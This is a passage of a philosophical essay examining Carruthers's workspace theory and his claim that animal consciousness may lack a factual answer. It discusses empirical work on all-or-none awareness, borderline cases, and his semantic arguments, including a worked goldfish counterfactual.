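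They played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people, at several volumes around the threshold of hearing, and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Near the threshold, people's ratings of how audible the vowel was formed two clusters, one around zero and one above 50%. A gradual model best described the brain activity for the first 250 milliseconds, and the switch model best described it from then until about 700 milliseconds. When people reported hearing nothing, activity in this later period stayed close to its level on trials without a vowel, even when the vowel was louder.

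In another session, the same people heard the sounds while doing unrelated tasks, so they didn't have to report or decide anything about the sounds. The switch-like pattern remained. The researchers sometimes interrupted to ask what was on people's minds, and 19% of the time they said it was the sound. Brain activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds after the sound predicted whether they would give that answer.

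These results are good evidence that the switch is not just part of deciding what to report. But one late wave appeared only when people had to report the vowel. The waves at 436 and 576 milliseconds in the 2005 experiment belong to the same family, so their all-or-none pattern may be partly due to the task.

Sergent and colleagues mention that others have found a similarly nonlinear rise in late activity in infants and nonhuman primates. Carruthers can accept this finding, because his doubts about infants and monkeys mainly concern their consumer systems.

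### Evidence that awareness is graded

Other experiments have found that people do use the middle of the scale. In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard (2006) responded to Sergent and Dehaene by comparing ways of reporting, and contrasted their conclusion with the view that conscious perception varies continuously in clarity. *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* lists studies in which people reported medium visibility for masked shapes, moving dots and faint gratings. Sergent and Dehaene found such reports with masked words but not in the attentional blink. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn later found them with words in the attentional blink too.

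The scale may explain some of the disagreement. Sergent and Dehaene's had 21 points, and *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* notes that only the two ends had labels. Eiserbeck and colleagues suggested in 2022 that people found so many points hard to use and fell back on the ends. Lopez reports in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness* (2024) that when Eiserbeck's team used a simpler scale ("not seen", "slight impression", "strong impression" and "clearly seen"), people spread their answers across all four points. They gave lower ratings more often when the second target came soon after the first, which left them less attention for it.

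Some brain recordings also point to gradual change. *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity* reports that an auditory cortex response that some researchers link to awareness appeared even when people missed a tone. A threshold model fitted the data poorly. A workspace theorist can answer that the auditory cortex supplies the workspace with its input, so gradual activity there is unsurprising. Sergent and colleagues also found gradual activity before 250 milliseconds.

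*Development of emergent processes and threshold of consciousness with levels of processing* describes a compromise in which awareness arises suddenly or gradually, depending on how far the brain processes the stimulus. Lopez discusses a version in which colours and shapes become conscious gradually and words do so all at once. This would be a problem for Carruthers, because the switch would be sharpest for the conceptual content that he leaves out of experience. Lopez also suggests that access to a word's meaning may be all-or-nothing while the experience is not. However, Sergent and colleagues found the same switch-like pattern with simple high and low tones, though they tested only five people with these tones.

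Carruthers could explain medium ratings by saying that some features of a stimulus enter the workspace while others stay out. If you see a face's outline but not its expression, "slight impression" is a reasonable answer, even if the outline is fully conscious. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* makes this explanation less convincing. Its participants judged only one feature, the gist of a scene, and the difficulty of their other task affected how graded their awareness of it was. But the study does not rule out that consciousness is sometimes all-or-none.

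Ratings may be unable to settle whether consciousness is all-or-nothing. Someone who chooses "brief glimpse" might have been only partly conscious of the picture, or fully conscious of having glimpsed it. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that no current method can tell these apart. Carruthers can therefore treat any medium rating as a full experience of something faint. But by the same reasoning, ratings that cluster at the two ends may show only that people rarely saw anything faint in those experiments. The recordings support him better than the ratings do, but they show a switch in the brain's processing, which is a switch in consciousness only if his first premise, or something close to it, is true.

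### Is one state more conscious than another?

Andrew Lee (2022) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the main objections to degrees of consciousness fail. He thinks that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory is correct, and that most theories imply it does. Some philosophers object that "more conscious" makes no sense when "conscious" means phenomenally conscious. Lee and Mankowitz reply in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that it does make sense to ask whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

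Lee's view threatens both the premise that consciousness has no degrees and Carruthers's use of it. Carruthers rejects several theories because they would allow degrees. If we need to know which theory is true before we can say whether consciousness has degrees, he can't use the absence of degrees to choose between theories. He would answer that introspection settles whether there are degrees before we choose a theory. But introspection of faint experiences shows at most that they are definitely conscious, and Lee can agree with that.

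Lopez compares two arguments about whether consciousness comes in degrees. Tim Bayne and colleagues argued in 2016 that it does not, because it requires a subjective point of view, which nobody can have to some degree. One could argue instead that it does, because it requires attention, which has degrees. Lopez considers both arguments inconclusive as they stand, because a requirement can have degrees even if the thing that requires it does not. For example, a candidate needs votes to win an election and can get more or fewer of them, but cannot partly win.

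Lopez thinks attention is more closely tied to consciousness than votes are to winning, because attention helps make up an experience as well as causing it. Carruthers agrees that a content needs attention to enter the workspace. But he can reply that attention only pushes the content over the threshold, and that extra attention makes it sharper without making it more conscious.

### Borderline cases that nobody could imagine

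Schwitzgebel argues that consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does. He lists four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious beings, or some beings fall in between. Few people accept either of the first two. A sharp line might have to separate two almost identical species of toad, or two stages of human evolution. Schwitzgebel says that others, including the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, have defended borderline cases, some on evolutionary grounds and others because of in-between states such as waking up.

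Schwitzgebel's main reason is that nearly every scientific theory explains consciousness by something that varies by degree. He includes workspace theory, and cites Carruthers's own book for how much workspaces vary across species. Both accept this variation, but Schwitzgebel concludes that consciousness has borderline cases, while Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether a creature is conscious when its mind doesn't fit the human pattern.

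Simon notes that even a step in neural activity is gradual on a fine enough timescale, so ignition may not give consciousness a sharp boundary, even in humans. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about water, which freezes suddenly by everyday standards but passes through intermediate states. In the 2005 recordings, brain responses to seen and unseen words diverge more than 150 milliseconds before the first all-or-none wave. If a content is spreading through the brain during that time, Carruthers has to say whether it is conscious yet.

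Carruthers could reply that consciousness is all-or-nothing on the timescale of ordinary experience. This is reasonable as a claim about the brain, but it weakens the introspective argument. He says that partial consciousness makes no sense. If so, it makes no sense even for a tenth of a second, and no ordinary brain process starts sharply enough to be identical with consciousness. If he allows brief borderline states, he can no longer say that longer ones are inconceivable.

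Schwitzgebel adds that a sudden transition usually changes many things together. When water freezes, for example, you can stand a coin on it or stub your toe on it. Falling asleep, waking and going under anaesthesia don't always bring such a coordinated change in the brain and behaviour. If consciousness switched on at an exact moment while little else changed, it would have almost no effects. This is compatible with Dehaene's claim that sudden transitions are typical, because Schwitzgebel denies only that every transition is perfectly sharp.

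The remaining objection is that we can't imagine a borderline case of consciousness. Schwitzgebel admits that this intuition is strong, but replies that we are attempting something impossible. To imagine a borderline state from the inside, we try to imagine what it is like, but there isn't definitely anything it is like. If we succeed in imagining a feeling, we have imagined a conscious state instead of a borderline one. Similarly, someone who looked at a crowd through a filter that showed only definitely bald people would never see a borderline case, but would be wrong to conclude that there were none.

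This is a serious objection to Carruthers's examples, because the mumble and the misty shape are states that we can remember or imagine, so they were always going to be definitely conscious. Carruthers can say that first-person concepts fix what we mean by consciousness and leave no room for borderline cases. But a concept can mislead us about whether what it picks out has sharp boundaries. Schwitzgebel suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that metals shaded gradually from lead into gold and that a sharp line divided living things from lifeless ones. They would have been wrong about both, though they could talk about gold and living things perfectly well. Carruthers himself holds that the concept "this feeling" reveals very little about the state it picks out, so it is hard to see how it could reveal that the state has no borderline cases.

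### Indeterminate without being vague

The philosophers Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon argue that the concept of consciousness cannot be vague. Antony says that to understand a vague concept, you must be able to imagine a series of cases that runs from one that clearly doesn't fit it to one that clearly does. For "bald", you can imagine removing hairs one at a time. Antony finds nothing that could be varied to produce such a series for consciousness. Having a point of view won't work because anything with one is already conscious, and brain structure won't work because we can't tell from our concept of consciousness which structures matter.

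Simon argues in a 2017 article that a concept is vague only if it has a borderline case that any competent speaker could recognise as one. Falling asleep slowly may not be such a case, because experience could still stop at an exact moment, even if you can't tell when. The same is true of listening to a sound that gets quieter until you are unsure whether you hear it. Schwitzgebel replies that these arguments show limits in how we think about consciousness but establish nothing about its boundaries.

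Even if Antony and Simon are right about vagueness, the word "conscious" could be indeterminate in another way. Schwitzgebel quotes an example from Papineau about a traditional word for whale oil. Traders introduce a petroleum product that looks the same and does the same job. The word applies to the new product if it referred to anything with that look and use, but not if it referred to a substance from whales. How people had used the word may not settle which it meant. Each meaning still gives a clear answer, so the new product is not somewhat whale oil in the way a man may be somewhat bald.

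Simon was tempted to read Carruthers as using "all-or-nothing" to mean that consciousness is not vague, and "no fact of the matter" to mean that it is indeterminate in some other way. This reading would make the two claims consistent, and it fits Carruthers's own remark that the problem is neither vagueness nor ambiguity. But supporters of rival theories could draw the same distinction. A supporter of integrated information theory, for example, could say that consciousness is never vague, although in some cases nothing settles whether it is present. Carruthers could then no longer reject the theory just because it leaves some cases unsettled.

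Simon therefore prefers his narrower version of the premise, which covers only the states of determinately conscious beings. This version makes the evidence for ignition clearly relevant, because a theory with a threshold can explain why adult human states divide neatly into conscious and unconscious, very short intervals aside, while a theory without one may not be able to.

Simon doubts this version because it rules out every form of indeterminacy in the states of conscious adults, which is harder to show than that consciousness is not vague. Our inability to imagine half an experience may not be enough to show it. The narrower premise also doesn't apply to salmon unless we already know that they are conscious, so unlike the original premise, it leaves open that a salmon is a borderline case.

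### What the argument loses without the premise

If consciousness has degrees, a creature whose workspace partly resembles ours might be less conscious than we are. There would then be a fact about how conscious it is, though a single number could not always express it, because species differ from us in several respects. Carruthers's conclusion would be false for any creature that is at least slightly conscious.

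Borderline cases would be less of a problem than Carruthers's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter. Whether a salmon is conscious might still have no yes or no answer, but "it is a borderline case" would be an informative reply, as it is about a man who is losing his hair. There might also be few borderline cases. Schwitzgebel's illustration of his view counts apes and dogs as definitely conscious, whereas Carruthers applies his conclusion to monkeys as well as salmon.

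Michel would rather give up the intuition that consciousness has no degrees than the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. He agrees with Birch that the two intuitions are equally strong and that Carruthers treats them unequally. Carruthers also has a positive semantic argument, which does not require consciousness to be all-or-nothing. He asks what would have to be true for another creature to have a state like *this*, and concludes that even the best answer does not determine whether most animals have one.

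## Why would a partial workspace leave the question without an answer?

Carruthers claims that consciousness is globally broadcast content and that it has no degrees. These claims are compatible in adult humans, but they conflict in species whose workspaces only partly resemble ours. On the first claim, those species should be partly conscious, but Carruthers says that nothing can be. Barcellos sets out the reasoning as two arguments, one concluding that consciousness isn't gradual and the other that it is gradual among nonhuman animals.

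In *Human and Animal Minds*, Carruthers gives up the assumption that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. Some people would instead conclude that workspace theory is false. He rejects this because the theory fits the concept of consciousness in the human case, and he doesn't think a theory of human consciousness has to accommodate our intuitions about animals.

Carruthers still has to rule out solutions less drastic than denying that there is a fact of the matter. We might look for a natural kind, such as a core mechanism that many species share, and count every creature that has it as conscious. We might instead say that consciousness comes in degrees, depending on how similar a creature is to humans, or count a creature as conscious if it is similar enough.

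### Differences in several directions

Carruthers's book surveys research on animal minds. As Simon summarises it, a central workspace is common across species, and some animals can reason and hold back an impulse. One important difference is metacognition, or thinking about one's own mental states. Carruthers believes that this depends on the ability to work out what others are thinking, and he sees little evidence of that ability outside the primates. Barcellos adds that no known animal has a system for verbal report.

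These differences matter to Carruthers because, he says, we can't separate the states our phenomenal concepts pick out from their causal roles. For example, when I think "this feeling" about a toothache, I am in a state that I can also describe to a dentist, brood over and consider when planning my week. Other creatures have some of these roles in an early form and lack others entirely.

Barcellos thinks that the mismatch affects humans too. On Carruthers's account a conscious state is a kind of representation, and Barcellos argues that representing something is a matter of degree. Wings evolved gradually from limbs that weren't wings, and representations presumably evolved gradually from states that represented nothing. Carruthers can use this example, since it gives him another way in which other creatures may differ from us. Barcellos's other example is a drawing that looks like a rat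 or like a man's face, and he says that our perception passes gradually from one to the other. Even if he is right, Carruthers already allows that what a viewer sees can change by degrees, and denies only that the viewer could be in a state halfway between seeing something and seeing nothing.

### Consciousness by degrees of similarity

In his 2017 talk, Carruthers considered the proposal that an animal is conscious to the degree that its global broadcasting resembles ours. He was more open to degrees of consciousness then than in his later blog posts, and suggested that perhaps only our concept of consciousness is all-or-nothing, while other species can have the property it refers to to some degree. But he had two objections to the proposal, and neither depends on the intuition that half-consciousness makes no sense.

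Carruthers doubts that there is a single measure of similarity for science to discover. A bat has wings like a bird and suckles its young like a mouse. Biologists group it with the mouse because they classify by descent, but an engineer who wanted to copy its flight would group it with the bird. Further study of the bat wouldn't show that either was wrong. Similarly, we can't say whether a monkey's mind or an octopus's is more like ours without knowing the purpose of the comparison. Wanting to find out which is more conscious doesn't help unless we already know which similarities matter to consciousness.

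His other objection is that we have no way to tell where the scale starts. Temperature has an absolute zero, which physicists discovered, but similarity to humans has only a top. Even a thermostat resembles us slightly, because one part of it passes information to another. If any similarity is enough, thermostats are a little conscious. If consciousness requires more similarity than that, we need a reason to start the scale at one point rather than another.

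This limits what Carruthers's opponents gain by allowing degrees of consciousness. They could say that a monkey is somewhat conscious on any sensible choice of starting point. But a bee might be slightly conscious on one choice and not conscious at all on another, so they still couldn't say whether it is conscious.

### The midpoint rule

We could avoid the need for a zero by using two fixed points from the human case, conscious perception and everything the human brain does unconsciously. Carruthers's examples of unconscious processes are the dorsal control of movement, habits, sleepwalking, percepts we don't attend to, and some emotional reactions and learning. Under the midpoint rule, a creature's experience is conscious if it is more similar to human global broadcasting than to these unconscious processes. The boundary would be vague, but the rule might still sort most creatures.

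A rule like this works well for some colours. For example, a shade could count as red if it is closer to central red, Carruthers's term for the most typical red, than to central yellow. The boundary then falls somewhere in the oranges, about where most people would put it. Carruthers then replaces yellow with blue. Orange is closer to red than to blue, so the rule now makes every orange a shade of red. It also has to group green with either red or blue, though green isn't much like either.

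Other species may have mental states that resemble neither our conscious perceptions nor our unconscious ones. A bee's perception of a flower, for example, may be too flexible to resemble a human habit and too limited in its uses to resemble conscious sight. The rule would still classify the bee's perception, but the classification would tell us little about it.

The rule also needs a measure of similarity, so the earlier problem remains. The result may also depend on which unconscious process we use for comparison. A salmon's perception might be more like our conscious sight than like dorsal control, but more like sleepwalking than like conscious sight. According to Simon, Carruthers concludes that the rule would leave us with more indeterminacy.

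### An invented example

Suppose we could score how closely two systems match an adult human in five capacities, where 1 is a full match. The scores, weights and threshold are invented.

| Capacity | System A | System B | Equal weights | Memory-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Planning | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inhibition | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Self-reflection | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
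| Report | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

System A remembers very well but can't report anything and hardly reflects on its own states. System B reports fluently but has a poor memory and little self-control. A system's overall score is the sum of its capacity scores, each multiplied by its weight, and we count the system as conscious if that score reaches 0.5.

With equal weights, A scores 0.48 and B scores 0.56, so only B is conscious. With the memory-heavy weights, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.47, so only A is conscious, though neither system has changed. Dropping report and weighting the other four capacities equally also reverses the original verdicts, since A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.475. If we keep all five capacities with equal weights but lower the threshold to 0.45, both systems are conscious.

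According to Black, the real choice is about which consumer systems matter. We might think it most important that broadcast contents reach higher-order thought, or reasoning and decision-making, or we might think that reaching short-term memory is enough. A different set of animals counts as conscious under each answer. Although experiments could correct our assessment of an animal's memory, Carruthers thinks that none could show we had given memory the wrong weight.

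The weights wouldn't matter for a system that scored at least 0.6 in every capacity, because it would pass on any weighting. According to Black, Carruthers concedes that scientists may be justified in judging an animal conscious if its mind is so like ours that it passes on "any reasonable way of weighting the different components and dimensions". Carruthers thinks that very few animals would pass, and perhaps none.

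The word "reasonable" matters because every animal scores zero for verbal report. An ape that scored 0.9 in each of the other four capacities would reach 0.5 unless report carried more than about 44% of the total weight, and many people would find that much weight unreasonable. But it is hard to see what makes it unreasonable if nothing in our concept of consciousness favours one weighting over another. If something in the concept does rule it out, then the concept partly constrains the weights, and Carruthers would have to show that this constraint is too weak to settle the question for apes and monkeys.

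### The negative semantic argument

Carruthers argues from the way we use phenomenal concepts that no weighting is the correct one. When I think "this feeling", I don't intend the concept to cover every creature that resembles me to a particular degree, and nothing else in my use of it sets a limit. He calls this the negative semantic argument and concludes that we could stipulate a boundary but not discover one.

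Many words get their meaning partly from experts. Someone who knows little about arthritis can still talk about it because doctors know what it is. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, explains that we can't rely on experts in this way for consciousness, because the textbooks refer us back to our own experiences. Our beliefs about a thing can also help determine what our word for it refers to. But a materialist like Carruthers thinks that many of our beliefs about consciousness are false, including the belief that it is irreducible, so they can't make the concept refer to the right property.

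Birch describes Carruthers's problem as a choice between two properties: having a global workspace of some kind, and having one with the specific architecture of the human workspace. In adult humans the two always occur together, so everything a person has ever called "this feeling" has involved both. A monkey may have the first property without the second.

The word "dead" raised a similar problem when doctors began to use ventilators, which can keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working. Before then, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to ask which of them mattered. Many countries now legally count such a patient as dead, but people still disagree about whether lawmakers recognised what death had been all along or chose a new definition. Carruthers would say that anyone who draws a line between conscious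 and unconscious animals is choosing a definition. If we all agreed to use equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, "the monkey is conscious" would become true or false, but only because of our agreement.

Simon replies that other things besides use help give a word its reference. He cites the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued in 1982 that our use of words doesn't fully determine what we take them to refer to. In Kripke's best-known example, "plus", people have only ever added numbers within a limited range. Their sums fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition within that range and gives 5 for anything larger. "Plus" still means addition, so a word can have a determinate reference even when use doesn't settle it, because something else may. Simon suggests that natural kinds may do this by attracting the reference of our words.

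Another possibility is that the usefulness of the concept might determine the weights. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that a concept refers to whatever property explains why our inferences with it succeed. For example, if I consciously see something now, I will probably remember it later, whereas unconscious perception rarely leaves such a memory. Birch suggests that Shea's proposal could help with Carruthers's version of the problem, because the right property would have just enough architectural detail to explain such links. In the invented example, memory would then matter a great deal. But adults can infer just as reliably that they will be able to describe what they consciously see, and explaining why that inference succeeds requires a system for report. Shea's proposal therefore gives weights only once we have decided which inferences to explain.

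Black thinks introspection can supply some of the missing guidance. He argues that conscious experience presents a unified, constantly updated map of ourselves and our surroundings, which we use to make decisions. If he is right, decision-making matters more than speech. That wouldn't tell us exactly how much more, but Carruthers concedes that it is enough for an animal to qualify under every reasonable weighting, so his opponents don't need to find a single correct one. Each weighting they can rule out makes it easier for an animal to qualify.

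### What would be left to discover?

Carruthers concludes that once we had a complete functional and neural description of a monkey or a bee, there would be nothing left to discover about its mind. Eric Thomson, commenting on Carruthers's post, objected that this doesn't follow. Thomson thought that if cats are conscious but the isolation of phenomenal concepts prevents us from knowing what their experiences are like, we should look for new ways of knowing rather than conclude that there is nothing to know. He suspected Carruthers of tacitly assuming verificationism, the view that a claim has no meaning unless some possible evidence could show whether it is true. Thomson considers that view seriously flawed.

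Carruthers answered that the lack of a verdict on cats counts against his theory only if we assume that qualia exist, meaning that experience is something over and above what science can describe. This is a good answer to the charge of verificationism, because he concludes that there is no hidden fact from the claim that qualia don't exist, not from our inability to find one.

Thomson replied that he was assuming only that experiences are real, and that a theory is incomplete if it leaves open which creatures have them. He imagined alien scientists who begin with no theory of consciousness and study cats for a long time. They might never learn what it is like to be a cat, but he thought they should at least discover that cats have experiences. In the same way, Mary knows in her black-and-white room that other people see colours.

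Thomson is right that someone can reject qualia and still expect an answer. Being water is not an extra property beyond the positions and types of the molecules in a glass, but those molecules still make it true that the glass contains water. The facts in a complete description of a monkey might likewise make it true that the monkey is conscious. By denying qualia, Carruthers shows at most that the monkey's consciousness would be nothing beyond those facts. To show that they leave the question unanswered, he needs the negative semantic argument or the one in *The Positive Semantic Argument*, which concerns how a creature would judge its own states if it had our dispositions to judge.

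### A double standard about intuitions

Carruthers thinks no future science could challenge the intuition that consciousness has no degrees. But he expects science to overturn the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. When a dog has a thorn in its paw, for example, most of us feel that either there is something it is like for the dog or there isn't, even if nobody can find out. Birch objects that Carruthers has no good reason to treat the two intuitions differently, since both belong to our ordinary concept of consciousness.

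Workspaces vary so much that Carruthers can't combine his theory with both intuitions. That conflict alone doesn't show which of these to drop, so it doesn't explain why the question would have no answer. Someone could accept workspace theory and all the evidence about animals, and conclude that consciousness has degrees or borderline cases.

Birch thinks future research may lead us to reconsider whether consciousness has degrees, but is unlikely to persuade us that there are no facts to discover beyond healthy adult humans. In his 2022 article he goes further and argues that materialists should give up what another philosopher called the "intuition of sharpness", that consciousness is always definitely on or off. Brain structures evolved through tiny changes, so a theory that identifies consciousness with any of them should allow borderline cases. Birch treats this as a counterintuitive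 consequence that materialists must accept, along with the impossibility of zombies, which Carruthers already accepts.

Michel sides with Birch, but he doesn't think we have to choose between the two intuitions. The evidence for workspace theory is too weak to make us abandon either, so we could give up the theory instead.

Carruthers does not appear to have answered Birch directly. His closest reply is the remark in his book that a theory of human consciousness needn't fit our intuitions about animals, especially since these vary so widely. Michel agrees but says that this misses the point. People disagree about which animals are conscious, but probably not about whether there is a fact of the matter. Intuitions about degrees of consciousness do vary, as Lee and Mankowitz's dispute with their opponents over "more conscious" shows. If disagreement is a reason to discount an intuition, it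 counts more heavily against the intuition about degrees, which Carruthers keeps.

Carruthers could offer a better defence by explaining where the second intuition comes from. People who believe in qualia think of a feeling as something extra that a creature either has or lacks, so they assume there is always a fact about whether it has one. Once we stop believing in qualia, we lose that reason. But the same explanation works for the first intuition. Carruthers himself rejects the picture of consciousness as a light that comes on inside a creature, and that picture would also make it seem absurd that the light could be neither on nor off.

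Carruthers also says nothing in our use of phenomenal concepts settles whether they apply to a salmon, yet he is sure they can't apply to it by degrees. He might answer that a concept that allowed degrees would be different from ours. But he would then have to explain why this one feature of our concept carries over to other species when nothing else about it does.

In the 2022 article, Birch finds it hard to avoid the conclusion that, on Carruthers's kind of materialism, "consciousness" could refer equally well to a neural mechanism that only mammals have or to a function that many other animals share. He considers this a troubling consequence. The question of whether birds, fish, insects and octopuses are conscious would then have no answer. But if monkeys have both the mechanism and the function, they are conscious whichever one the word refers to. Carruthers reaches a different conclusion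 about monkeys because he thinks the word might also refer to something that requires the full human architecture.

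## What would make it true that another creature has states like mine?

Carruthers allows that one question would remain even if we knew everything about how a monkey's mind works and how it compares with ours. A person can attend to one of their own experiences and ask, as he does in *4. The Negative Semantic Argument*, whether the monkey's mind contains a state like *this*. Anyone who has had a headache understands the question, so Carruthers needs to explain why it has no answer. He does so in *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, on The Brains Blog, by working out what would make the answer yes.

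### From "this" to "like this"

In *3. Reducing the Phenomenal*, Carruthers describes phenomenal concepts as private. People who use them follow no public rules, don't defer to anyone else's usage, and aren't trying to pick out whatever underlying property a scientist might find. He thinks that when we talk about consciousness in public, we are inviting other people to attend to their own experiences.

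This privacy causes no trouble while I think only about myself. But if I ask whether a monkey has a state of the same sort, I need to know what "same sort" means. Carruthers can't say it means having the same quale, because he thinks there are no qualia. He also denies that "this" refers to a natural kind, though some of his critics disagree.

That leaves the thinker's own dispositions to judge, meaning their tendencies to make particular judgements when they encounter particular things. Suppose I sip a coffee and think "this taste". On Carruthers's account, tomorrow's coffee has the same taste if it would set off the same tendencies in me.

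Carruthers uses a comparison to explain how this could work beyond one's own mind. Someone about to move to a new city walks around one part of it and exclaims that this is the sort of neighbourhood where the family should live. No single property lies behind the remark. The wide pavements, the quiet and the bakery on the corner may all contribute, but the visitor has noticed only some of these things and couldn't list them. "This sort" has no official definition, and the visitor isn't deferring to estate agents. Even so, another neighbourhood may or may not be of this sort. He suggests that it is if someone with exactly the same dispositions as the visitor would judge it to be on seeing it.

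The version for minds, which Barcellos quotes from the book, concerns the most general phenomenal concept. Carruthers writes it as "this-E", and it covers experience of any kind, whereas "this-R" covers only the experience of red. In simpler words, the condition is as follows:

*A creature has states like this if, supposing that the dispositions behind my use of "this" were present in the creature, they would lead to the judgement that some of its perceptual states are like this.*

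A visitor can judge a neighbourhood without changing it. Nobody can visit a monkey's mind, so Carruthers places the judge inside it, which is the source of most of the difficulties with his argument.

### Why adults pass and monkeys don't

Carruthers's condition is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if things were different. We usually evaluate counterfactuals by imagining a situation that differs from the real one only as much as necessary. To decide whether a glass would have broken if I had dropped it, I imagine the same glass above the same stone floor and change only whether I let go.

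For another adult, the counterfactual requires hardly any change. A colleague can already think about her own experiences, and her dispositions are roughly like mine. Even while she is absorbed in a football match and not thinking about her experience, she counts as having states like mine, because she would judge that she was having experiences like *this* if the question came up. Carruthers told a reader that the counterfactual is true for any "normal fairly mature human".

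According to Barcellos, Carruthers treats people's ability to grapple with the hard problem as good evidence that they have thoughts of this kind. Barcellos replies that intuitions about the hard problem seem less widespread than that suggests, and that people from different cultures may have different dispositions. But the condition requires only the judgement that one is having an experience. Two people can disagree about whether an ice cream is pleasant, or whether zombies are possible, and still agree that eating the ice cream is an experience.

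A monkey's mind would have to change a great deal for it to have my dispositions, because my use of "this" relies on explicit, reflective thought about my own perceptual states. If we gave the monkey that capacity, we would be imagining a creature with a much more human mind than the monkey we asked about. Carruthers therefore calls the counterfactual "unevaluable" and concludes that there is no fact about whether the monkey has states like *this*.

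That conclusion needs more support. Every counterfactual describes a situation unlike the real one, and even a large difference needn't stop us from evaluating it. If goldfish were as big as whales, nobody would keep them in bowls. But a counterfactual can be true and still not answer our question if the change it supposes interferes with the very thing we are asking about. For example, if you opened your fridge to find out whether the light is on while the door is shut, you would see a light, but only because opening the door switches it on. Carruthers's counterfactual about the monkey may have the same problem. It may well be true, but it may describe a monkey that differs from the real one in the respect we are asking about.

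### The goldfish problem

Simon applies the condition to a goldfish. We look for the nearest possible situation in which the fish, or its closest equivalent, has my dispositions to judge. To have them, it needs a global workspace and the human capacity for self-reflection that goes with one. The altered goldfish then considers its own states and judges, correctly, that some of them are like *this*. Carruthers's condition then implies that the real goldfish is conscious, whatever is going on in its head. Simon comments that this is too easy a way to establish that a goldfish is conscious.

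Goldfish definitely meet Carruthers's condition, which is a problem for him because he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether they are conscious. Almost any animal would meet it, since the alteration supplies whatever the animal lacked. A reader of The Brains Blog asked why Carruthers applied his conclusion only to animals and not to plants, lakes and mountains. Carruthers could answer that a mountain fails the condition because it has no perceptual states. He can't say the same of goldfish, or even of insects, because he thinks they perceive.

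The outcome is different for a particular state of the goldfish, such as its perception of a flake of food. The altered goldfish might have the equivalent of that perception in its workspace, and would then judge that the perception is like *this*. But an equally small alteration could leave the perception outside the workspace, as a masked word stays outside ours. The real goldfish is equally close to both altered fish, so nothing settles whether its perception of the flake is conscious.

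This variation supports Carruthers. We could know about every neuron in the goldfish and still find several equally small alterations that lead to different outcomes, so the indeterminacy doesn't come from ignorance. The variation is also a better reason for his conclusion than the one he gives on the blog, where he says only that we have stopped thinking about the animal's real mind.

Despite this variation, if every altered goldfish has some conscious state, the real goldfish still meets Carruthers's condition for having one, although none of its states is definitely the conscious one. Simon finds it unclear whether Carruthers would accept this odd result or conclude that we can't make sense of attributing consciousness to animals at all. Simon thinks that either way, some questions about animal consciousness have no factual answer. But if Carruthers accepted the result, it would still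 be a fact that the goldfish as a whole is conscious, and he denies that there is any such fact.

Carruthers could require that the alteration leave the goldfish's perceptions, and everything they do, exactly as they are. The fish could then no longer pass the test just because we had rebuilt its mind. But no alteration could meet this requirement, because a system can judge a perception only if the perception reaches it, and the perception would then be doing something new. On the standard account of counterfactuals, anything follows trivially from an impossible supposition, so it would be true that the altered goldfish would judge its states to be like *this*, and also true that it would judge them not to be. That would give "unevaluable" a clear meaning and suit Carruthers well, but he would have to explain why the requirement should be so strict.

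### Lacking the concept of experience

One reader of the blog raised the simpler worry that monkeys and infants may lack the *concept* of consciousness and still be conscious. Similarly, a goldfish has weight even though it has no concept of weight.

Carruthers replied that the concept of consciousness is first-personal. Consciousness is what a person is thinking about when they think, "All *this* will be gone when I die." Asking whether another being is conscious means asking whether it has states like *this*, and he holds that his counterfactual settles what would make that true. He repeated that the counterfactual is true of mature humans and that we can't evaluate it for a being that is incapable of such thoughts about its own perceptions.

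Carruthers's condition is about what the monkey would judge if we supplied the concept, so he isn't arguing that the monkey is unconscious because it lacks the concept. The reader has misunderstood him on that point. But his reply mostly restates the condition, which the reader had given a reason to doubt. A goldfish's weight doesn't depend on what the fish would judge if it could read a scale. Similarly, I can apply "this" only to my own states, from the inside, but it doesn't follow that a creature must be able to make the same judgement to have a state like *this*.

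Carruthers's earlier theory strengthens the worry. He no longer holds that only perceptions available to higher-order thought are conscious, but the capacity for higher-order thought still matters. On his current view, there is a fact about whether a creature is conscious if and only if it has that capacity.

We can test whether the capacity matters this much by imagining a smaller change. Suppose we add a single consumer system to a monkey's brain, one that makes judgements as I do and receives whatever the monkey's workspace already broadcasts. Receiving the broadcast doesn't alter it, so the new system needn't change what the monkey perceives.

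There is some evidence that the new system would have something to receive in a monkey. Carruthers cites Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2012), who recorded from single cells in monkeys during binocular rivalry. Cells in the prefrontal cortex that respond to faces were active when, and only when, the face was the dominant image, even though the monkeys were just watching and prepared no response. Carruthers says that, strictly speaking, this is evidence only that the monkeys had access to the image, but access is all the new system needs. If a monkey's workspace is a lot like ours, there is also an obvious place to connect the system, so the outcome might not vary as it does for the goldfish.

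Carruthers would probably answer that the new system changes the monkey's perception, since he thinks we can't separate states like *this* from their causal roles. A perception that becomes available to higher-order thought would then be a different kind of state.

This answer causes Carruthers a further problem. If a state has to be available to higher-order thought to be like *this*, then the real monkey definitely has no such states, and the answer to the original question is no. If it doesn't need to be available, the new system leaves everything relevant as it was, and we can use its judgement to answer the question. Carruthers can avoid both answers only by saying that nothing settles whether availability to higher-order thought is necessary. But that is the negative semantic argument, which he gave before he introduced the counterfactual, so the positive argument seems to depend on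 it at its most important step.

### Looking in from outside

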